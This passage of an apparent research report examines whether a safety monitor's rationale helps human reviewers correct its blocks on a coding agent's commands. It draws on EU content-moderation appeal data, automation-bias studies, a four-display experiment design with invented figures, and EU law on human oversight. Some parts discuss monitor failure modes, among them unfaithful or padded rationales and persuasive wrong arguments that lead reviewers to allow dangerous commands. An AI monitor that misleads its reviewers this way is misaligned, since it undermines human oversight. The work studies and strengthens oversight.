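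Online shops reversed even more, with 93.5% at SHEIN and 90.3% at Google Shopping. Some of these reversals may not have corrected an error. If a shop rightly removes a product because the seller hasn't supplied a safety certificate, it can restore the product once the seller supplies one. In the terms used for the housing case, the seller had recourse. In a table of reversals, this would count the same as the photographer's case.

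### Automated and human decisions

None of these reversal rates separates decisions made by machines from decisions made by people. The DSA does require some of the data needed to separate them. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that platforms must disclose in each statement of reasons whether they used automated systems, and that large platforms must regularly report the error rate of their automated moderation.

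Platforms also send their statements to the public DSA Transparency Database. Researchers can use it to count decisions that involved automation, but platforms file each statement when they restrict the content, before any appeal. Comparing reversal rates for automated and human decisions would require matching each statement with the outcome of a later appeal.

A platform's reported error rate is useful only if it comes from an independent check of a random sample of decisions. If the platform counts successful appeals as errors, it will miss every wrong decision that nobody appealed. Dividing successful appeals by the total number of appeals would just give the reversal rate.

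YouTube's figures from 2020 allow a rough comparison between periods with more and less human review. When the pandemic kept many human moderators away from work that year, YouTube let automated systems remove more videos without human review. It reported removing over 11 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Users appealed fewer than 3% of those removals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%.

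If users were as selective as before and the reviewers made no mistakes, a rise from a quarter to a half means the odds of a removal being wrong tripled. The true change could have been larger or smaller, since a different mix of removals probably brought a different mix of appeals. Besides automating, YouTube deliberately accepted more wrongful removals to leave up fewer harmful videos, and a human team with the same instructions would also have made more of those mistakes.

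The episode also shows how far apart the reversal rate and the minimum error rate can be. Fewer than 3% of removals were appealed and YouTube reversed half of those, which is at most about 15 of every 1,000 removals. In the same three months, the reversal rate was therefore 50% and the minimum error rate was around 1.5%, though the actual error rate could have been anywhere above that minimum.

### Whether users can contest the stated reason

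Article 17 requires a statement of reasons to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that this standard has no benchmark. Each platform therefore largely decides how much detail to give.

The photographer's case shows why detail matters. Suppose Facebook had told her only that "the photo breaks our rules on adult nudity" (the wording is invented). She would have known the rule but not which part of the photo supposedly broke it. If Facebook had instead said "the photo shows an uncovered nipple", she could have pointed to the blurring, and a reviewer could have checked her answer in seconds.

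Most of the research on real statements suggests they are closer to the first kind. One study that Ranucci and colleagues review found that nearly half of the platforms it examined gave no meaningful information beyond the required category. Another found that the free-text explanations were often formulaic and machine-generated. Eßer and Spanakis matched TikTok's statements with the best-fitting clauses in its terms, then annotated 100 statements by hand. They concluded that both the statements and the clauses were often broad, and that many were catch-alls.

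The database's form may encourage this. Over 99.8% of statements cite a breach of the platform's terms rather than of a law. Platforms must also choose one of seventeen categories, including "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories such as the protection of minors.

Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the platform's terms, so a platform can nearly always choose the catch-all category truthfully. Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort the rules of 31 services into the seventeen categories, and it chose the catch-all more often than any other. This result is much weaker evidence, because only about 30% of the specific categories it assigned in a test sample matched a human annotator's.

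These studies measure how specific the statements are, not whether they are true. The database leaves out the moderated content for privacy reasons, so a researcher can't check a reason against the post. A platform might also give the user more detail than it sends to the database.

Complaints from users' representatives suggest that many users don't get a specific explanation. In *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a legal complaint about Facebook, the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues that generic explanations leave users with little to argue against. This is one side's case, but it matches what the research found in the database.

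#### Appeals without an argument

A specific reason helps only if the user can answer it. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they disagreed or submit evidence when they appealed. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission made the commitment binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry it out.

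Facebook and Instagram are among the few services that account for most internal complaints. If the Commission's finding was right, many of the reversals in the totals came from appeals in which the user made no argument and the appeal only caused Meta to look at the post again. For instance, a different moderator might have noticed the blurring in the picture without knowing what reason Facebook had given the photographer.

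A second review can correct an error even if the stated reason was false or useless, so the reversal totals can't show that users succeeded by refuting reasons. They also can't show that reasons don't matter, since a clear reason may have helped some people decide whether to appeal. If users with weak cases decided not to appeal after reading a convincing statement, that statement would have raised the reversal rate before any reviewer saw the case.

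Meta's reversal rates before and after the new text box can be compared, but any difference will be hard to interpret because reviewers will have more information and different people may appeal once they can explain themselves. If the rate rises from 35% to 45%, either change could be responsible.

In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) also lists unjustified account suspensions among the problems the commitments leave unsolved. A text box would let a suspended user argue her case, but an outside body would still need to see the post that led to the suspension.

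### How far the record applies to AI monitors

Content moderation differs from the review of a coding agent's commands in who objects, who decides and what happens if the decision is wrong.

| | Moderation appeal | Blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| Who objects | A user who wants her post back, or someone who reported a post | The agent's user, if she notices the block |
| Who decides | The platform's staff or an outside body | The user herself, or the monitor after her approval |
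| Evidence | The post, if the platform supplies it | The command and the session's log |
| Time to a decision | 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe | Usually minutes |
| Harm from a wrongful reversal | A harmful post returns until the platform removes it again | Possibly permanent, such as the loss of a colleague's work |

People who appeal usually know their own case, as the user in the branch example does, but an employee who reviews an agent's log for someone else usually lacks that knowledge. Appellants' success is therefore poor evidence of how well that employee would do.

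Appellants also want to win, so a user who knows that her post broke the rules may still appeal if she has nothing to lose. A reviewer with no stake in the post then decides. In Claude Code, the person who wants a command to run can often authorise it herself. She has some reason to be careful, because the command could destroy her own work, but a colleague whose branch she deletes has no say. A separate reviewer offers some protection against self-interested overrides, although he probably knows less about the case.

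The moderation figures also include decisions by people, fixed filters and older classifiers. Even a decision that a platform labels as automated may not have come from a language model, and a machine may have written the statement of reasons after a person made the decision. The reversal rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a language-model monitor is wrong or its rationale is unfaithful.

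Selection can also skew the overturn rate for monitors. In the earlier example with 100 dangerous actions among 10,000, Claude Code's monitor raised 83 correct flags and 40 false ones. Suppose the agent finds another route after most blocks, and the user contests only 20 of the false flags and four of the correct ones. If she checks each one perfectly, she will release 20 of 24 commands, or 83%, even though only about a third of all the monitor's flags were false.

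A developer who saw the 83% figure might loosen the monitor and let more dangerous commands through. To find the error rate, the developer would have to check a random sample of all flags, including uncontested ones.

Reviewers should be able to get the evidence more easily with coding agents, because the command and the log are already in the user's own session. But a user who opens Claude Code's list of recent denials still has to find the command itself in the conversation. Until she does, she is missing the main evidence, much like Appeals Centre Europe when a platform sends it a suspended user's profile biography but not the post.

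## How to build and test a review that can correct the monitor

The easiest improvement would be to show the reviewer the blocked command next to the notice of the block, and no other remedy can work until she can see that command. Six further changes might then help her tell false flags from correct ones. Much of the evidence for these six comes from other kinds of work, so a company that adopts one should measure its effect.

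### Listing every ground and citing the log

A monitor could list every ground for its verdict and cite the line of the log that supports each one. In the branch example, it might write:

1. The request does not mention remote branches (message 3).
2. The deletion pattern matches old-billing, which a colleague updated yesterday (line 212).

A user who refutes the first ground can then see that the second still stands.

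Arunkumar V changed the usual prompt to also ask models for every ground for a denial, meaning each rule or missing permission behind it. This improved recourse validity for every open model that had room to improve. When a denial had several grounds, explanations that fully stated only one gave the applicant a way to reverse the decision 49% of the time, about the same as those that stated none (48%). The share rose to 75% for explanations that stated two or more. But these denials followed fixed rules and a program scored the explanations, so the results don't show that people would review better with a full list.

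Citing a line should make each ground quicker to check, though the evidence for that comes from the experiments with mazes and fact-checking.

Long lists of grounds also make false flags harder to overturn. Suppose a reviewer refutes 80% of unfounded grounds and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. She overturns a false flag with one ground 80% of the time. If it has three, she must refute them all, and she succeeds only 51% of the time, assuming her mistakes are independent. But long lists also make her less likely to overturn a correct flag by mistake. If a correct flag has one sound ground and two unfounded ones, she overturns it only 6% of the time, compared with 80% if the monitor had given just one of the unfounded grounds.

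A monitor could also pad its list with facts that don't matter. Arunkumar V notes that an explanation citing every fact the applicant could change always counts as recourse-valid, so Arunkumar V also measures how many of the cited facts belong to a real ground. Padding is a realistic worry because the models in Mehta's experiment often reported nonexistent hints when told to look for them. A simple program could confirm that line 212 exists and contains the quoted text, but not that the line matters to the verdict.

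### Judging the evidence before seeing the verdict

One remedy is for the reviewer to read the request, the command and the log, and record whether the command should run, before the software shows her the monitor's verdict. She may then change her answer, but the software keeps both answers. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests this for work that isn't urgent, partly because comparing the two answers helps to detect automation bias.

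The EDPS also cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. This shows why a company might hide the verdict from reviewers at first, but it doesn't show that hiding it solves the problem.

Recchia and colleagues give some reason to doubt that an early estimate helps, because their freelancers all made one and still became more confident in the model's wrong answers. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the estimate, so it can't show whether the estimate helped. But a reviewer whose first judgment is close to a guess has little reason to stick to it when the model disagrees.

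A reviewer who sees only flagged commands knows the monitor's verdict before she starts. To hide the verdict, the company would have to mix in commands that the monitor had allowed. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, adding one allowed command for each of the 123 flagged ones would double her work. She would also find almost no misses, because only about 0.2 of the added commands would be dangerous on average.

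Reviewers may also rush their first answer to get to the monitor's verdict. In one of the maze experiments that Stanford HAI describes, workers could give up some of their pay for an AI's suggestion, and they valued that help more when the mazes were harder. Reviewers may therefore be most tempted to skip an independent judgment in the cases where it would be most useful.

### Stating what would change the verdict

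A company could require the reviewer to write down a fact that would reverse her decision, then check whether it is true. Before upholding the block on the deletion, she might write, "This block is wrong if nobody has used the matching branches for six months", and look up when they were last used. This should counter the habit of searching only for evidence that the monitor was right.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which software supplied the opposing arguments. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions after talking with GPT-3.5. Those who also read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than someone who accepted all its answers. Sekwenz and colleagues found a much larger benefit, but their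 participants were doing a different task, reporting illegal posts.

Writing a counterargument takes more knowledge than reading one. A reviewer who doesn't know how teams use branches may not think of the dates. She could also choose a condition because it is easy to check, or paste the same sentence into every case. The company would need to check whether reviewers verified the facts they named.

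### Adding a second judge

A second reviewer can judge the case after the first, knowing what the first decided, or at the same time without knowing. The EDPS describes both as versions of the "four-eyes principle" and says the parallel version reduces the influence of the first judgment. To get that benefit when reviewing a monitor's verdict, the company should also withhold the monitor's rationale from the second reviewer, because a coherent but wrong argument could mislead both reviewers in the same way.

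The effect depends on how the company combines the two decisions. The table assumes that each reviewer has a *c* of 60% and a *w* of 10%, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | *c* | *w* |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% |
| Overturn only if both reviewers agree to | 36% | 1% |
| Overturn if either reviewer wants to | 84% | 19% |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 65% | 3% |

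Only the last rule improves both rates. That rule requires an average of 2.3 reviews per flag if 40% of flags are false. Requiring both reviewers to agree to a release may suit deletions, where a wrongful release causes lasting damage, but it leaves nearly two thirds of the false flags in place.

Real gains would be smaller, because cases that mislead one judge often mislead another, as seems to have happened with the monitor and the testers in Anthropic's trial. If two reviewers always made the same mistakes, the second would add to the cost without correcting any errors. A second language model would be cheaper than a second person, but it might make the same mistakes as the monitor.

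### Giving each reviewer fewer cases

People in Anthropic's trial caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, which suggests that reviewers would do better with fewer cases. The EDPS gives two examples of how pressure can weaken oversight. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices could correct an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued rather than for accuracy. Because several things went wrong at once, neither case shows how much a lighter workload would have helped.

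A reviewer who checks fewer cases can leave fewer errors overall, even if they correct fewer of the monitor's errors. The next table uses invented figures for a reviewer who has one hour and a queue in which 40% of flags are false.

| Pace | *c* | *w* | False flags corrected | Right flags overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 flags, two minutes each | 40% | 20% | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 flags, six minutes each | 70% | 5% | 2.8 | 0.3 |

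The reviewer reduces the number of errors by 1.2 at the faster pace and by 2.5 at the slower pace, but the slower pace leaves 20 flags unreviewed, about eight of them false. The EDPS warns that people whose cases aren't selected for review may suffer errors that nobody notices. It recommends more scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, which would also raise the share of reviews that find something to correct.

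### Planting known errors in the queue

Some X-ray screening systems insert fictional images of threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tell the operator whether she caught them. According to the EDPS, this technique, called Threat Image Projection, keeps operators alert, though the EDPS gives no trial results. It also cites research in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias.

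A company could similarly plant known false flags among the real ones its reviewers see. It would also have to plant known correct flags, or a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score. With 100 planted false flags and a *c* of about 50%, the company could estimate *c* to within about 10 percentage points. Because it would know the right answers immediately, it could also pay reviewers for accuracy, which helped in the maze experiments.

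Planted errors take up reviewers' time and can also change how reviewers judge. If 50 of the monitor's 1,000 flags are false, adding 100 planted false flags raises the share of false flags from 5% to 14%. Reviewers who notice may become more willing to overturn any flag, which would raise *w* as well as *c*. The company must also make sure that a planted command can't run even if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic did this by changing only the text on the screen.

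### An experiment with four displays

A company could adopt all of these remedies without learning whether the rationale helps reviewers. To find out, researchers could collect commands that a real monitor flagged, half of them rightly and half wrongly. The false flags should be the monitor's own mistakes, because a rationale made up for a planted error might not go wrong in the same ways as a real one. Researchers must also establish independently which flags are right, for example by running the agent in test projects where they know who uses each branch.

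The software would assign each reviewer at random to one of four displays and give her a random selection of the cases, so that every case appeared in all four:

- **Evidence only:** the request, the command and the log.
- **Verdict:** the same evidence, with the monitor's decision to block the command.
- **Rationale:** the same evidence and verdict, with the monitor's reason.
- **Reversed:** the same evidence, with a decision to allow the command and a rationale written to defend that decision.

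With every display, the reviewer decides whether the command should run. *c* is the share of wrongly flagged commands that reviewers allow, and *w* is the share of rightly flagged commands that they allow. Both rates are based on the monitor's original flag, even where the display hides or reverses it, so researchers can compare all four displays. The table shows invented results.

| Display | *c* | *w* | *c* − *w* |
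|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Verdict | 45% | 10% | 35 points |
| Rationale | 50% | 8% | 42 points |
| Reversed | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

Comparing the verdict display with the evidence-only display isolates the effect of knowing what the monitor decided. Reviewers who saw the verdict were more reluctant to allow commands in general, and slightly worse at choosing which ones to allow.

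Comparing the rationale and verdict displays answers the title question, because they differ only in the rationale. In this example, the rationale adds seven points to *c* − *w*. But reviewers who saw the rationale did only two points better than those who saw the evidence alone, so most of the benefit comes from undoing the harm done by the verdict. A company with these results might do nearly as well by hiding all of the monitor's output from reviewers.

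The reversed display tests whether reviewers can tell a good argument from a bad one. Its rationale supports the right decision when the command is harmless and the wrong one when the command is dangerous. Discerning reviewers would accept the argument only for harmless commands, so *c* would be higher than in the rationale display and *w* would stay low. In the example, *w* rises from 8% to 50%, which means that the monitor's support persuaded reviewers to allow many dangerous commands. Researchers would need a fifth display, with the reversed verdict and no rationale, to find out how much of this increase came from the argument rather than the verdict.

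Monitors probably make more mistakes on difficult cases, so a low *c* in the rationale display could mean that the cases were hard rather than that reviewers deferred to the monitor. The reversed display helps distinguish these explanations because it shows the same cases with the right verdict. If reviewers then get most of them right, difficulty alone doesn't explain the low *c*.

### How many judgments the experiment needs

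Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, a probability known as power. To detect a rise in *c* from *c*₁ to *c*₂, the number of judgments of wrong verdicts in each display is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] / (*c*₂ − *c*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or 385. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so each display needs about 390 judgments of wrong verdicts, or about 1,560 for all four.

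That calculation assumes independent judgments, but one reviewer's judgments tend to be similar because some people defer more than others. If each reviewer judges *m* wrong verdicts and the correlation between her judgments is *ρ*, researchers should multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten wrong verdicts each and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises from 390 judgments to about 570. Researchers also need many different cases. If twenty reviewers all judged the same 20 false flags, they would produce 400 judgments, but the results might depend on a few unusual commands.

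Detecting a change in *c* − *w* takes more judgments because *w* is also an estimate. If *w* is 20% in both displays and *c* rises from 50% to 60%, detecting the ten-point gain in *c* − *w* takes about 640 judgments of wrong verdicts and 640 of right ones per display. The whole experiment then needs about 5,100 judgments, before any allowance for correlation. Recchia and colleagues planned for a similar number in their main experiment, with 106 people answering 48 questions each, so one research team could collect that many.

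A small benefit would be much harder to detect. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised *c* − *w* by 2.4 points. Researchers would need about 12,000 judgments of each kind per display to detect a gain of that size reliably.

Making half of the flags false gives the experiment equal statistical power for right and wrong verdicts, but it may also change how reviewers behave. Recchia and colleagues raise this objection to earlier experiments in which a model argued for the wrong answer half the time. A reviewer who knows that a monitor is usually right may defer to it for that reason alone, and an experiment with an unreliable monitor would miss that effect. Researchers could repeat the comparison between the verdict and rationale displays with a realistic share of false flags. But if only 5% of flags were false, they would need 7,800 judgments per display to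 get 390 judgments of false flags.

### What EU law requires of human review

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. It covers high-risk AI systems, whose providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must, as appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
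- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 of the AI Act. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A monitor that blocks a coding agent's commands would not normally count as high-risk, so for most such monitors Article 14 is a useful standard rather than an obligation.

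Article 14 requires providers to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the requirement will be hard to enforce. For example, a provider might add the notice "Do not rely too heavily on this system" but leave the reviewer with two minutes per case.

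The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. Either person can therefore block an identification, just as either reviewer can overturn a flag under the rule in the earlier table. This catches more false identifications but also rejects more correct ones.

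#### Human involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) explains how courts and regulators have decided whether a human reviewer's involvement puts a decision outside that rule.

In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. It also held that an automatically produced credit score can itself count as such a decision if it strongly influences whether a lender grants a loan. On that reasoning, a monitor's flag could count as one even if a person formally approves it.

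Reviewers need guidance on interpreting a monitor's output and criteria for their decisions. A Portuguese university planned to use exam software that scored students' likelihood of cheating, and argued that its professors would make the final decisions. In 2021, Portugal's data protection authority rejected that argument because the professors had neither guidance nor criteria, so they might routinely confirm the scores.

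The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion about Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. The court rejected Uber's argument that its staff had reviewed the decisions. It found that these reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

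Spain's data protection authority came to the opposite conclusion in 2022 about the dating app Grindr, whose employees analysed automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts. Mike questions whether that reasoning still holds after SCHUFA, particularly for platforms that moderate millions of items a day. On Mike's reading, the answer now depends on whether the employee has the ability and opportunity to reach a different conclusion.

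The Court of Justice also addressed rationales in a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. It ruled that people must receive an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, so that they can contest the result. Sweden's data protection authority had gone further in 2022, when it fined the payments company Klarna. It held that Klarna should have disclosed the circumstances that always lead to a refusal of credit (grounds, in this report's sense), not just the types of data it used.

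Article 22 would probably not cover a blocked deletion, which rarely has a significant effect on anyone's life. It is more likely to cover the suspension of an account that someone needs for work. The rule could also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed their position on amending data protection law. Earlier in the negotiations, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise had dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, had opposed the proposal.

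### Which duties the experiment could test

Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum for *c* or a maximum for *w*. In its paper, the EDPS calls for standard measures of how well oversight works, but says it is not offering a legal interpretation. The four displays, with a few additions, could provide evidence on some of the requirements.

| Requirement | What the experiment could show |
|---|---|
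| Awareness of automation bias (Article 14) | How much the verdict sways reviewers, and whether a warning reduces the effect |
| Correct interpretation of the output (Article 14) | Whether *c* − *w* is higher with the rationale than without it |
| Power to override (Article 14) | Nothing, because every participant has this power |
| More than nominal human involvement (Article 22) | Whether reviewers overturn wrong verdicts more often than right ones, with and without written criteria |
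| Oversight that improves decisions (the EDPS's definition) | Whether review leaves fewer errors than the monitor alone |

For the last of these, researchers would have to combine *c* and *w* with the real share of flags that are right. In the invented results, reviewers with the rationale had a *c* of 50% and a *w* of 8%. At those rates, review reduces errors only if fewer than about 86% of the monitor's flags are right.

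Test cases with known answers are important for judging human involvement, because a reviewer's agreement with the monitor proves little by itself. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or 95% of its recommendations may have been right. Sarra, a legal scholar whom Mike cites, would require an organisation to prove that a person materially intervened in the individual decision. That is difficult to prove when the reviewer upholds a correct verdict, since careful checking and automatic approval produce the same result. The reviewer's record on planted errors would at least show whether she can depart from the monitor when it is wrong.

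A laboratory experiment can't show whether reviewers feel free to use their power to override the monitor at work. The advisers in Poland had formal authority to override the algorithm, but some of their managers told them not to. The EDPS also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. To test this, a company would have to plant errors in its reviewers' ordinary queue, including some that would be inconvenient for the company to correct.
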